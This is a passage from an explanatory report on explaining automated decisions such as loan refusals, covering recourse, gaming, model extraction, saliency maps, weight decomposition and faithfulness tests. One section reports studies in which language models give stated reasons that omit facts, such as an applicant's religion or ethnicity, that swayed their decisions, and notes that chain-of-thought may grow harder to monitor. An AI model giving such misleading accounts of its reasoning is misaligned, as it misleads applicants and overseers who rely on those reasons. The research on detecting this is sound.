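In the loan example, suppose the applicant reaches an income of €50,000 and a debt share of 40%, but the lender has meanwhile raised the deduction per percentage point of debt share from 3 to 3.2. The score is now 592, and the lender refuses again. If the lender had based its letter on a target score of 620, the letter would have given the required income as €55,000, and the applicant would have passed with 612. That safety margin requires the applicant to earn an extra €5,000, which is unnecessary if the model stays the same.

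Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could instead promise to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period. This seems fairer than a large margin because the lender decides when to retrain the model. It also gives the lender a reason to give only advice that makes people more likely to repay.

### Whether some groups have to change more

Two applicants may need the same increase in income, but one can get it through a promotion while the other needs a second job. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues that ignoring such individual limits can leave some groups with recourse they can't use. In its case study with partly artificial loan data, disparities were strongest when people's limits were correlated with their gender and race.

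Comparing average costs among refused applicants can hide another inequality. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay a loan. The lender wrongly refuses 10 in one group and 30 in the other, and each of them needs €10,000 more income. The average cost per refused person is equal, but spread over everyone who would repay, it is €1,000 in the first group and €3,000 in the second. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, use this measure, known as *social burden*:

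burden = average cost for qualified people who are refused × share of qualified people who are refused

In tests on census data, adjusting a model so that qualified people in every group had the same chance of approval increased the burden on the worst-off group in eight of nine comparisons. The researchers' own method retrains the model with more weight on qualified people who get advice that is hard to follow. In one comparison by race, it reduced the worst-off group's burden from 4.56 to 3.01 without losing accuracy. The gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because the better-off group's burden fell further. A regulator that looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, even though both groups had a higher burden under it.

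A lender's method of searching for counterfactuals also affects who has to change more. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared 3,357 counterfactuals across five datasets. The search method made a statistically significant difference to the gaps between groups, but the type of model did not. Copying the nearest accepted person in the data put a greater burden on disadvantaged groups. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate answers and selects among them, left almost no gap in the size or number of changes. Reweighting the training data to make approvals fairer widened the average gap in the size of changes from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1.

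These gaps are small, and the measure probably exaggerates them. Cavus and Yardimci sampled at most 50 refused people per group, and they counted a gap as zero whenever the disadvantaged group got advice that was easier to follow, so chance differences could only raise the average. Still, both studies found that making decisions fairer doesn't reliably make recourse fairer, so a lender has to measure the two separately.

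### Gaming and real improvement

One objection to counterfactuals is that they teach people to game the model by improving their score without becoming better qualified. For example, our applicant could borrow from a relative to pay off bank loans, which would lower the recorded debt share without reducing the total owed.

Gaming can also harm applicants who follow the advice in good faith. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company whose hiring model favours software engineers with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers, but applicants can fake GitHub activity with simple tools. If many do, the retrained model will stop counting this activity and will reject the people who had been told to be more active there.

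König and colleagues simulated this process with a causal model fitted to college admission data. After retraining, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80%. Causal recourse did equally badly because it too is designed only to change the model's output. The acceptance rate held steady among people who had followed advice restricted to the causes of good grades. The researchers had made the non-causal input easier to change, so the simulation shows what can happen when gaming the model is easy, but not how common that situation is. They also constructed a case in which even advice about causes fails after retraining.

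They recommend giving only advice that improves people's qualifications, which for a lender means changes that make repayment more likely. Barocas and colleagues see gaming as one example of the wider problem that an input can change in ways the lender didn't have in mind. The letter could reduce this problem by naming an action, such as "repay part of your existing debt without taking on new loans", instead of a target like "lower your debt share".

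Lenders could also respond by raising the pass mark. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that a higher pass mark encourages real improvement and discourages unqualified people from gaming, but pushes some qualified people into gaming. If our lender raised its pass mark to 620, an honest applicant with unchanged debt payments would need an income of about €46,700 instead of €43,400.

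### Revealing the model and its data

Each counterfactual also reveals where the model changes its decision, so someone who collects enough of them can build a copy. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes a copy that matched about 93% of the original's decisions after 1,000 queries. Giving each applicant several different counterfactuals lets them choose what to change, but it also makes the model easier to copy. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) cites work that reconstructed decision trees exactly, and a formula as simple as our lender's would also be hard to keep secret.

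One letter to one applicant reveals much less than 1,000 queries. A lender can limit how many answers each person receives, though an online tool that lets anyone try different inputs would be harder to protect. The objection also matters less if the lender doesn't need to keep its formula secret. SCHUFA publishes its points tables, so counterfactuals for its score reveal nothing new about the formula.

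The people in the training data may need more protection than the model. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei and Wang, 2026) shows that an attacker can use a set of counterfactuals to infer whether a person's record was in the training data, even without access to the model. The risk is most obvious when the search copies the record of the nearest accepted person, because the letter would then give one customer's financial details to another. Generating artificial cases avoids that direct disclosure, but the lender should still test whether the letters reveal whose records were in the data.

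## Explaining decisions by networks that read images and text

Income, debt share and credit history each mean something to an applicant, so a lender can turn their contributions into reasons. A network that reads chest X-rays instead receives the brightness of every pixel, and a grey image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels. The brightness of one pixel would not be an acceptable reason for a diagnosis, and darkening that pixel would hardly change the output.

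The earlier methods are harder to use at this scale. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, and even sampling is slow unless the analyst groups pixels into patches. A search for the nearest counterfactual often finds a pattern that reverses the diagnosis but is too faint for people to see.

Text has a similar problem. Language models split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the effect of each token depends on its neighbours. Suppose a reference in a loan file reads "She has never missed a payment". An attribution might count "missed" against the applicant and "never" in her favour, but the reason for the decision is the whole statement.

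### Slopes and heat maps

*Gradient saliency* measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, so the method takes little more time than the prediction. A heat map then highlights the pixels that would change the output most.

A slope measures only how the score responds to tiny changes in the actual image. Suppose a network's tumour score rises steadily from 0 to 0.9 as a patch of the scan brightens from 0 to 50, then stays at 0.9 for any brighter patch. If the patch has a brightness of 80, its slope is zero and the map leaves it blank, even though the patch produced the whole score.

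*Integrated gradients* solves this problem by averaging the slopes between a baseline image and the actual one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the image x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here f is the network's output, x is the actual image and x′ is the baseline image. As α rises from 0 to 1, every pixel moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. In practice, the software averages the slopes at a limited number of steps along the path. If the patch has a baseline of 0, its slope is 0.018 for the first five-eighths of the path and zero after that, so its attribution is 80 × 0.018 × 5/8 = 0.9.

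The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, provided that the output has no sudden jumps. The loan formula has one, the joint deduction. On the straight line from the middle person to our applicant, the slopes give −60 for income, −45 for debt share and −30 for history, a total of −135. The score falls by 175 because it also includes the joint deduction, which the slopes leave out. Neural networks usually have no such jumps, so if the total is wrong, the software probably needs more steps. A correct total doesn't show that the baseline was a sensible choice.

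With a black baseline, every pixel that is black in the scan gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This could hide the evidence for a collapsed lung, which appears on an X-ray as a dark area of air. A white baseline would do the same to the brightest pixels. Sarpong and Commey also list a blurred copy of the image as a possible baseline, but a broad haze over the lung looks much the same after blurring, so it would get little attribution.

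The choice of attribution method matters too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods on models that answer questions about images. It restored parts of the input, starting with those each method ranked highest, and scored how well the model's answer recovered. On one set of questions the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, and the best method there came second on another set.

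A heat map shows a clinician which parts of the image the network's output was sensitive to, compared with the baseline. This can expose a serious fault, such as when the map highlights the hospital's label in the corner of the scan, because the network may have learned which hospital treats the sickest patients. If the map highlights a spot on the lung, the clinician doesn't know whether the network responded to the spot's size, edge or density, or whether it can distinguish a tumour from a scar. Many maps also show only the strength of an influence, so evidence against a tumour looks the same as evidence for one.

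A plausible location is weak evidence that the map is right, because some methods produce nearly the same map after a researcher replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Finding out whether maps improve clinicians' decisions requires separate tests with clinicians.

### Measuring the influence of internal parts

Engineers who ask which parameters produced an output usually mean the weights. The simplest way to study an internal part is to remove it or replace its output with another value, then see what changes.

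Suppose the lender rebuilds the loan formula as a small network. One internal unit outputs 1 when debt share is above 40 and history is under 3, and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies this output by a weight of −40 and adds the result to the score.

| What replaces the unit's output | Refused applicant's score | Middle person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original network) | 465 | 640 |
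| Zero | 505 | 640 |
| Its population average, 0.075 | 502 | 637 |
| Its output for the other person | 505 | 600 |

Setting the unit to zero suggests that it has no influence on the middle person, while swapping in the applicant's value lowers that person's score by 40. The researcher has to choose a replacement value, just as a lender has to choose a baseline for inputs. Removing one part can also hide its role entirely if another part takes over the same job.

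These choices can change the conclusion. Mahale reports from a companion study that a claim about a network's internal workings changed in 73.2% of comparisons between two defensible analyses. The analyses varied in seven choices, including the replacement value.

Researchers score a ranking of internal parts by keeping the top-ranked ones, intervening on the rest and checking how much of the original output remains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a system to produce such rankings, does this at ten cut-offs, from the top 0.1% of parts to all of them. A good score means the kept parts are enough to reproduce a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what each part does.

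### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how a network's internal parts influence one another as the network produces one output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly start by training a replacement for some of the network's layers. The replacement has many more features than the original layers, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret.

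*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how to build the graph for a text. The points are the input words, the active features and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the source feature's activation multiplied by its influence on the target. If a feature for overdue debts has an activation of 2 and an influence of 1.5 on the output "refuse", the arrow between them has a strength of 3.

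*ADAG* (2026) interprets these graphs automatically. It works with the network's own neurons, drops those whose attribution is below a threshold, groups the rest and describes each group in words. The descriptions are easier to read than the graph, but any errors in the grouping or wording add to those already in the graph.

*DifFRACT* (2026) measured computing time and accuracy for two image generators, not for models that make decisions about people. One graph took an average of 46 minutes for one generator and 23 minutes for the other, on a single data-centre chip. The influences in the graphs had median rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.57 with the effects of removing the same parts from the original model. A bank could spend 23 minutes on a disputed case, but doing this for all 4.2 million payments that the fraud detector handles each day would take about 67,000 chips running continuously.

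### Splitting the weights into components

Attribution graphs mostly describe the signals that pass through a network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents VPD, a method that divides up the network's weights instead. The weights are stored in grids of numbers called matrices, and VPD rewrites each matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component detects one pattern in the incoming signals and outputs one pattern of its own.

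VPD looks for components of which the network needs only a few for any particular text. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged. Trying every combination would take too long, so VPD tests random combinations and also searches for the ones whose removal changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They found about 10,000 active components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. They used the components to trace how the model predicts closing brackets and gendered pronouns such as "his" and "her". They also edited some weights by hand to change its predictions about emotions.

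The components reproduce only part of the model's ability. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components VPD rated as important, the model predicted text no better than the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. When they also kept random portions of the unimportant ones, the figure was 27%. The loss is smaller than these percentages suggest, because a model learns fastest early in training. The prediction error rose from 2.71 to at most 3.02. But a longer search for damaging combinations of removals made the output collapse, so some components VPD rated as unimportant do matter.

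*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model about 120 times larger. The method links each component to the internal features it reads or writes. Among other things, it recovered the mechanism that language models use to complete a sentence with the right person's name, a standard test case in this field.

None of this research can yet supply the explanation that a lender or hospital owes a person. The best-understood behaviours are narrow ones, such as closing brackets, and nobody has shown that the components account for a whole credit decision. Even a complete account would be far too long. At 205 components per position, a 500-token loan application would involve more than 100,000 uses of a component, and the CJEU has held that a detailed description of every step is not an adequate explanation. These methods are more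 useful to a validator, who could look for a component that responds to an applicant's ethnicity and test whether removing it changes decisions.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are true

A language model can explain its decision when asked, and many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Either text can read like a record of how the decision was made and still leave out facts that influenced it. To check for this, researchers change one fact in the input and compare the effect on the decision with the stated reasons.

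*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions that language models leave out of their stated reasoning. One model suggested facts that might affect the decisions and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one of those facts. Seven other models then decided each case and gave their reasoning. The researchers counted an influence as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

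They found such influences in all seven models. These are some of the results from 2,500 loan applications:

| Difference between the two versions | Model | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Good instead of poor English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Formal instead of informal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Woman instead of man | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

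In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model gave the same debt-to-income ratio as its main concern in both versions, but treated it as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so an applicant or loan officer who saw only one would have no way to notice the influence of religion.

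The effects are small, and changing one fact in a text can accidentally change others. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested facts for this reason. As a check, they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85% of the hidden biases. The seven models all date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

A model that mentions more facts isn't necessarily less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant. The test could count such a remark as disclosure even if the background had influenced the decision.

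A newer audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), tested four models on 210 résumés and 14 jobs and found that their justifications often didn't match their decisions. It compares the stated reasons with the résumé and the hiring rules, so it can catch a model that overlooks a listed degree, but it can't show which facts influenced the decision. Unlike Arcuschin and colleagues, Roy and colleagues found little or no bias linked to names. Their models may be less biased, but the audit could also easily have missed a small effect, since a difference of 3 percentage points would change only about six decisions in 210.

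Another way to test a model's stated reason is to act on it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) takes cases where a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, adds the fact, and asks again. As a control, Rastogi adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The test used six small open models and quiz questions about films and people.

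In the first group of three models, the missing fact alone changed the choice about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone. The difference was not statistically significant in a second group of three models, or when the first group chose among six options instead of four. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the supposedly missing fact was already in the text. Quiz questions differ greatly from loan decisions, but a lender could run the same test on a refusal that cites missing proof of employment.

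*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks models to end their answers with a line listing the information they relied on. It distinguishes omissions, where the line leaves out something that influenced the answer, from false attributions, where it lists something that didn't. If a US lender copied such a line into a refusal notice, an omission could hide a principal reason for the refusal, and a false attribution could give the applicant a reason that didn't affect the decision.

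No single test settles whether a model's stated reasons are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results for the same model. Tests that change the model's inputs reveal only the influences that someone thought to test.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring, partly because models better at predicting text can do more without writing out their steps. A lender may not receive the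 full reasoning, since OpenAI provides only summaries for its reasoning models, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

A safer design for a lender is to have the language model extract facts, such as income and debt payments from an applicant's bank statements, and use a readable scoring formula to make the decision. The applicant can then check the extracted figures, and the reasons come from the formula. This doesn't work if the decision depends on a judgement that nobody can reduce to a few facts, such as the quality of a job applicant's portfolio.

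### Records for decisions by several agents and tools

Some decisions come from a chain of models and tools. One agent might fetch a credit report, another read payslips, and a third look for signs of fraud before a final step approves or refuses the loan. To find out which step caused a refusal, an investigator has to rerun the case with one step changed. Mahale sets out what a log must contain to make such reruns possible.

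The main difficulty is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can end differently by chance. In Mahale's simulated chain of four steps, when the later steps made new random choices, a step with no connection to the outcome had a measured effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval step that did matter. When the later steps reused their original random numbers, the unconnected step's effect was zero and the retrieval step's was still −0.5.

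Even then, a zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In about one run in ten, the retrieval step's direct effect exactly cancelled its effect through a later step. An investigator needs the original random numbers to recognise these cases.

| Purpose | What the log must hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the decision | The order and type of the steps, and which output each step used | The investigator must know what came before the changed step |
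| Reconstruct the decision | Every step's inputs and outputs, and the fixed rule that produced the final decision | There must be an original to compare with the rerun |
| Rerun one step | The key behind each random choice | Later steps can reuse the same random numbers |
| Rerun one step | The probabilities from which a model chose its words | The rerun can stay closer to the original |
| Rerun one step | The versions of the model, software and hardware | The same settings can give different results on another system |
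| Rerun one step | Outside data as it was at the time | The credit report may have changed since |
| Rerun one step | Which tools are unsafe to run again | A rerun must not send a second payment |
| Defend the result | Who holds each part of the log, for as long as the technical documentation exists | Several companies may have supplied the steps |
| Defend the result | The direction of each effect, and how often a calculation was impossible | Opposing effects can make a summary figure misleading |

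According to Mahale, most monitoring software already records enough to reconstruct a decision, but not enough to rerun one step reliably. Even with random sampling turned off, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts in an experiment Mahale cites, because the calculations varied with the load on the servers.

Most of these records add little to the cost. Recording the random keys is free if developers design the system to do it, but they can't add the keys afterwards. Storing the models' word probabilities costs the most. A company that doesn't store them can still estimate the effects, but with more uncertainty.

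The AI Act will not require such a log for credit decisions, because even when its postponed logging duty applies, it will set no minimum content for credit-scoring logs. Companies will have to keep these logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation. CK's dispute lasted years, so a log that the agency deleted after six months would have been useless. Keeping detailed logs for ten years could conflict with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, a question that Mahale leaves open.

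No provider has tried the full specification, and Mahale tested the calculations only on simulated chains. Changing one step at a time also handles interactions badly, as it did with the joint deduction in the loan formula. If a refusal required both a misread payslip and an outdated credit report, correcting either one would reverse it. The log could show that, but not how to divide responsibility between the two companies that supplied those steps.

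## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation of it. They change something, such as an applicant's income or the model's weights, use the explanation to predict how the output will change, and compare the prediction with the result. Tests that change one fact to reveal reasons missing from a language model's explanation work the same way.

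We can try these tests on two explanations of the loan refusal. Both compare the applicant with the person in the middle of the population. The first gives the Shapley values: −65 for debt share, −60 for income and −50 for history. The second replaces one input at a time and reports how far the score rises: 85 points for debt share, 70 for history and 60 for income. We calculated both exactly, but they rank income and history in opposite orders.

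### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, we replace the applicant's inputs with the reference values, starting with the input the explanation ranks highest, and record the score after each step. The explanation passes if the score moves towards the reference score faster than it would if we replaced the inputs in a random order. In an insertion test, we start from the reference person and put in the applicant's values in the same order.

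| Order of the changes | Deletion, starting at 465 | Insertion, starting at 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt share, income, history (Shapley values) | 550, 610, 640 | 595, 535, 465 |
| Debt share, history, income (single replacement) | 550, 580, 640 | 595, 525, 465 |

The Shapley order does better in the deletion test, where the score should rise quickly, but worse in the insertion test, where it should fall quickly. The results conflict because of the joint deduction. In the deletion test, replacing debt share already removes the deduction, so replacing history afterwards can add only 30 points. In the insertion test, inserting the short history triggers the deduction and lowers the score by 70 points, while inserting income lowers it by 60.

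We can also use the scores after two steps to test a notice that gives two reasons. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output changes when we replace the stated inputs. "Debt share and income" scores best on this measure, and replacing those two would have led to approval. *Sufficiency* measures how well the stated inputs reproduce the output when we replace all the others, and here "debt share and history" scores best.

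Both tests can create combinations of inputs that no real person could have, as the interventional version of SHAP does. *Remove and retrain* (ROAR) avoids this by hiding the top-ranked inputs throughout the data and training a new model. If the ranking is good, hiding those inputs lowers accuracy more than hiding random ones.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a ranking of inputs for the whole population instead of the explanation for one refusal. It may also fail to distinguish between attribution methods. Katakam used it to compare five methods on 30,000 credit card customers, and the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, ranged only from 0.374 to 0.383. Correlated inputs can also make the test misleading. If the data include both annual and monthly income, a retrained model can use one when the other is removed, so accuracy won't fall.

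### Checking the size of each contribution

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the inputs. *Infidelity* also checks the numbers, by comparing the change that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

A perfect explanation scores 0. For our two explanations, single replacement and Shapley values, we can predict the effect of replacing several inputs by adding up their contributions. When we replace only one input at a time, single replacement predicts every effect exactly, while the Shapley values are 20 points too low for both debt share and history.

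The result reverses if we test all seven combinations of one, two or three inputs. The Shapley values then have the smaller typical error (root mean square), at 15 points compared with 21 for single replacement. Single replacement counts the joint deduction twice, so it predicts that changing debt share and history together will add 155 points instead of 115. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester reports which changes they tried.

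### Planting a known answer

Testers can also create a task in which they know which inputs matter. The explanation passes if it ranks those inputs at the top and attributes almost no influence to the rest. Katakam's artificial tasks had 20 inputs, only five or six of which affected the outcome. On the linear task, SHAP gave 16% of its total attribution to irrelevant inputs and LIME gave 17%. On the task with interactions, SHAP gave them 50% and LIME gave them 63%.

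These very poor figures may not be due entirely to faulty explanations. If a network had learned to use some of the irrelevant inputs, an explanation that accurately reported this would still fail the test.

A safer test uses a model whose reliance on particular inputs is already known. A lender can run its explanation software on a formula like ours, where any error must come from the software or its settings. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for models that read text. Researchers add a telltale word to the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A method that passes may still work less well on the lender's real model.

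### Stability

To test stability, the lender first explains the same case several times with different random draws. If the stated reasons change, the method needs more draws. The lender then explains slightly different cases and measures *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the attributions within a chosen distance of the original case.

A large change in the explanation is a failure only if the model's output stays about the same. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30, a debt share of 41 and a history of 2 years. Compared with the middle person, the Shapley values are −53 for debt share and −50 for history. At a debt share of 40, both are −30. The explanation changes this much because the joint deduction disappears and the score rises by 43 points. A smoother explanation would be more stable but would hide the threshold.

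Stability can't show that an explanation is true. A letter that gave every applicant the same three reasons would be perfectly stable.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues test whether an explanation depends on the model. They replace a trained network's weights with random ones and explain the same case again. They randomise the whole network at once, one layer after another while keeping each change, and each layer alone while leaving the others unchanged. The explanation fails the test if it hardly changes.

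To apply this test to the loan formula, we replace its weights of 4, −3 and 10 with −2, 5 and 1 and drop the joint deduction. The applicant's Shapley values change from −60, −65 and −50 to +30, +75 and −3, so the method passes. A method that still gave the old values couldn't be describing the formula.

A companion test trains a second model on data with randomly shuffled outcomes, and again the explanation should change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists ways to measure the change, including rank correlation and, for heat maps, a score of how similar two images look. The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency.

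That failure may depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation passed. A hospital should therefore run the test on its own model and scans instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed.

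Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. The slopes LIME finds in the smallest neighbourhood around our applicant pass because they change with the weights, but they leave out the joint deduction.

### Choosing between tests that conflict

The conflicts in the loan example can also occur with other formulas. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a study from November 2026, rewrites eight tests in a common form. Each test chooses comparison cases, judges the model's output on them, and combines the judgements into a score. The study proves that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

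It argues that faithfulness is not enough, because explanations don't state exactly what they claim. "Debt share and income" could mean that the decision depended on those inputs or that they were enough to produce it. A comprehensiveness test checks the first claim, and a sufficiency test checks the second. A lender has to decide what its letter claims before it can choose a test.

The study applies this to the procedure Nair and colleagues developed for US refusal notices. It finds good reason to use a reference close to the approval standard, because a notice explains why the applicant wasn't approved, but Nair and colleagues' worked example uses a more favourable reference.

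The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In the study's example, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log odds of default by 4, while late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and card use, so a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would remove all 4. If the card-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

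Ranking by single replacement would solve this problem but create another. Suppose our lender deducted 40 points if either the debt share was above 40 or the history was under three years. For an applicant who met both conditions, replacing either input alone would leave the deduction in place, so the ranking would attribute it to neither. The study does not settle which ranking to use. For the loan, the simplest solution is to list all three inputs and mention the joint deduction separately. A lender with dozens of inputs could run both rankings and investigate any input that is high in one and missing from the other.

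### When methods disagree about one model

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work. They called for evaluation measures that could show which explanation to trust, but the available measures also give conflicting results.

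*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. This could help if it makes the model simpler. But agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are true of the model, since two methods that both fill in missing inputs with impossible values can make the same mistake.

Sarpong and Commey suggest finding out first whether the methods are answering the same question. They recommend four steps:

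1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs or groups of inputs.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they treat missing inputs.
3. Rerun each method with more draws or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

Our two explanations of the refusal already differ at the second step because they treat the applicant's other inputs differently. This difference is not an error, so the lender has to choose which question to answer.

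### When equally accurate models disagree

Even one method can give different reasons for the same decision if the lender changes the model. Under the simplified loan formula without the joint term, our applicant scores 486 and is still refused. Compared with the middle person, the applicant now loses 60 points for income, 57 for debt share and 40 for history, so the main reason changes from debt share to income.

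*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens on 24 datasets. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, kept only the cases where all five gave the same prediction (68% on average), and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
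|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.68 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.42 |

The disagreement affected the inputs that people would read about, since the three top-ranked inputs differed in 88% of the comparisons between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions under the tree-based XGBoost model and age under logistic regression. In census data on incomes, sex was often among the top three inputs for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor could reach different conclusions about discrimination depending on the model.

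Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models can't without extra terms. The loan example shows how interactions can produce a gap, but some of the measured gap may have other causes. The models were only roughly equal in accuracy, at 79% for logistic regression and about 82% for the trees. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model. With LIME, on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26.

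A follow-up experiment was meant to rule out chance differences in training. Pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. The perfect agreement is weak evidence because XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness, so the paired models were probably identical. Repeatedly trained neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55 with each other.

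Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, which is the average rank correlation between all pairs of models that agree on the prediction. Another model's explanation agreed 89% of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana recommends not treating any single explanation as definitive for cases scoring below 0.5.

That advice suits a validator who wants to know what drives defaults. A refused applicant is owed the reasons for the decision that the lender's model produced, and those reasons don't become false because another model would have produced a decision for different ones. A low score does show that the choice of model affected the reasons, which would be worth recording before the choice is final.

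### What an explanation can rule out

Even if the lender passes every test and sends an applicant correct attributions, the applicant may be unable to work out how the model treats anyone else, or even how it would treat a slightly different application.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap, and linear, in the sense of the Shapley axiom. It also assumes that the model could be very flexible. Under these conditions, for any attribution to an input and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, so someone who knows only the attribution can't do better than guessing whether the score rises or falls with that input.

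Suppose the lender changes the loan formula so that, between debt shares of 44% and 46%, each extra percentage point adds 3 points to the score instead of subtracting 3. The score at exactly 45%, the applicant's debt share, stays the same. The applicant's SHAP values, measured against the whole population, also stay at −60, −64.5 and −47.5, because the changes on either side of 45% cancel out in the average. But reducing the debt share to 44.5% would now lower the applicant's score by 1.5 points instead of raising it by 1.5.

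*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs, which supports combining related inputs before explaining a refusal.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a recipient can learn from several kinds of explanation. They start with a class F of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees, and define two smaller groups:

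- F_predict contains the models in F that give the applicant the same score as the real model.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation would also be the same.

They then draw a random sample of other cases. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of scores on that sample than the models in F_predict. This means the explanation must rule out some behaviour that the score alone did not.

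| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | A function with limited slopes that can't change abruptly |
| SHAP, interventional version | A tree of any depth, or a GAM whose curves are such trees | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
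| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | No such case among these classes | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The negative results rely on the fact that a very flexible model can behave as required at the explained case and do something else almost everywhere nearby. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the model can do the same around any finite number of cases. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest does constrain the model nearby, because anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. But most search methods can't give that guarantee.

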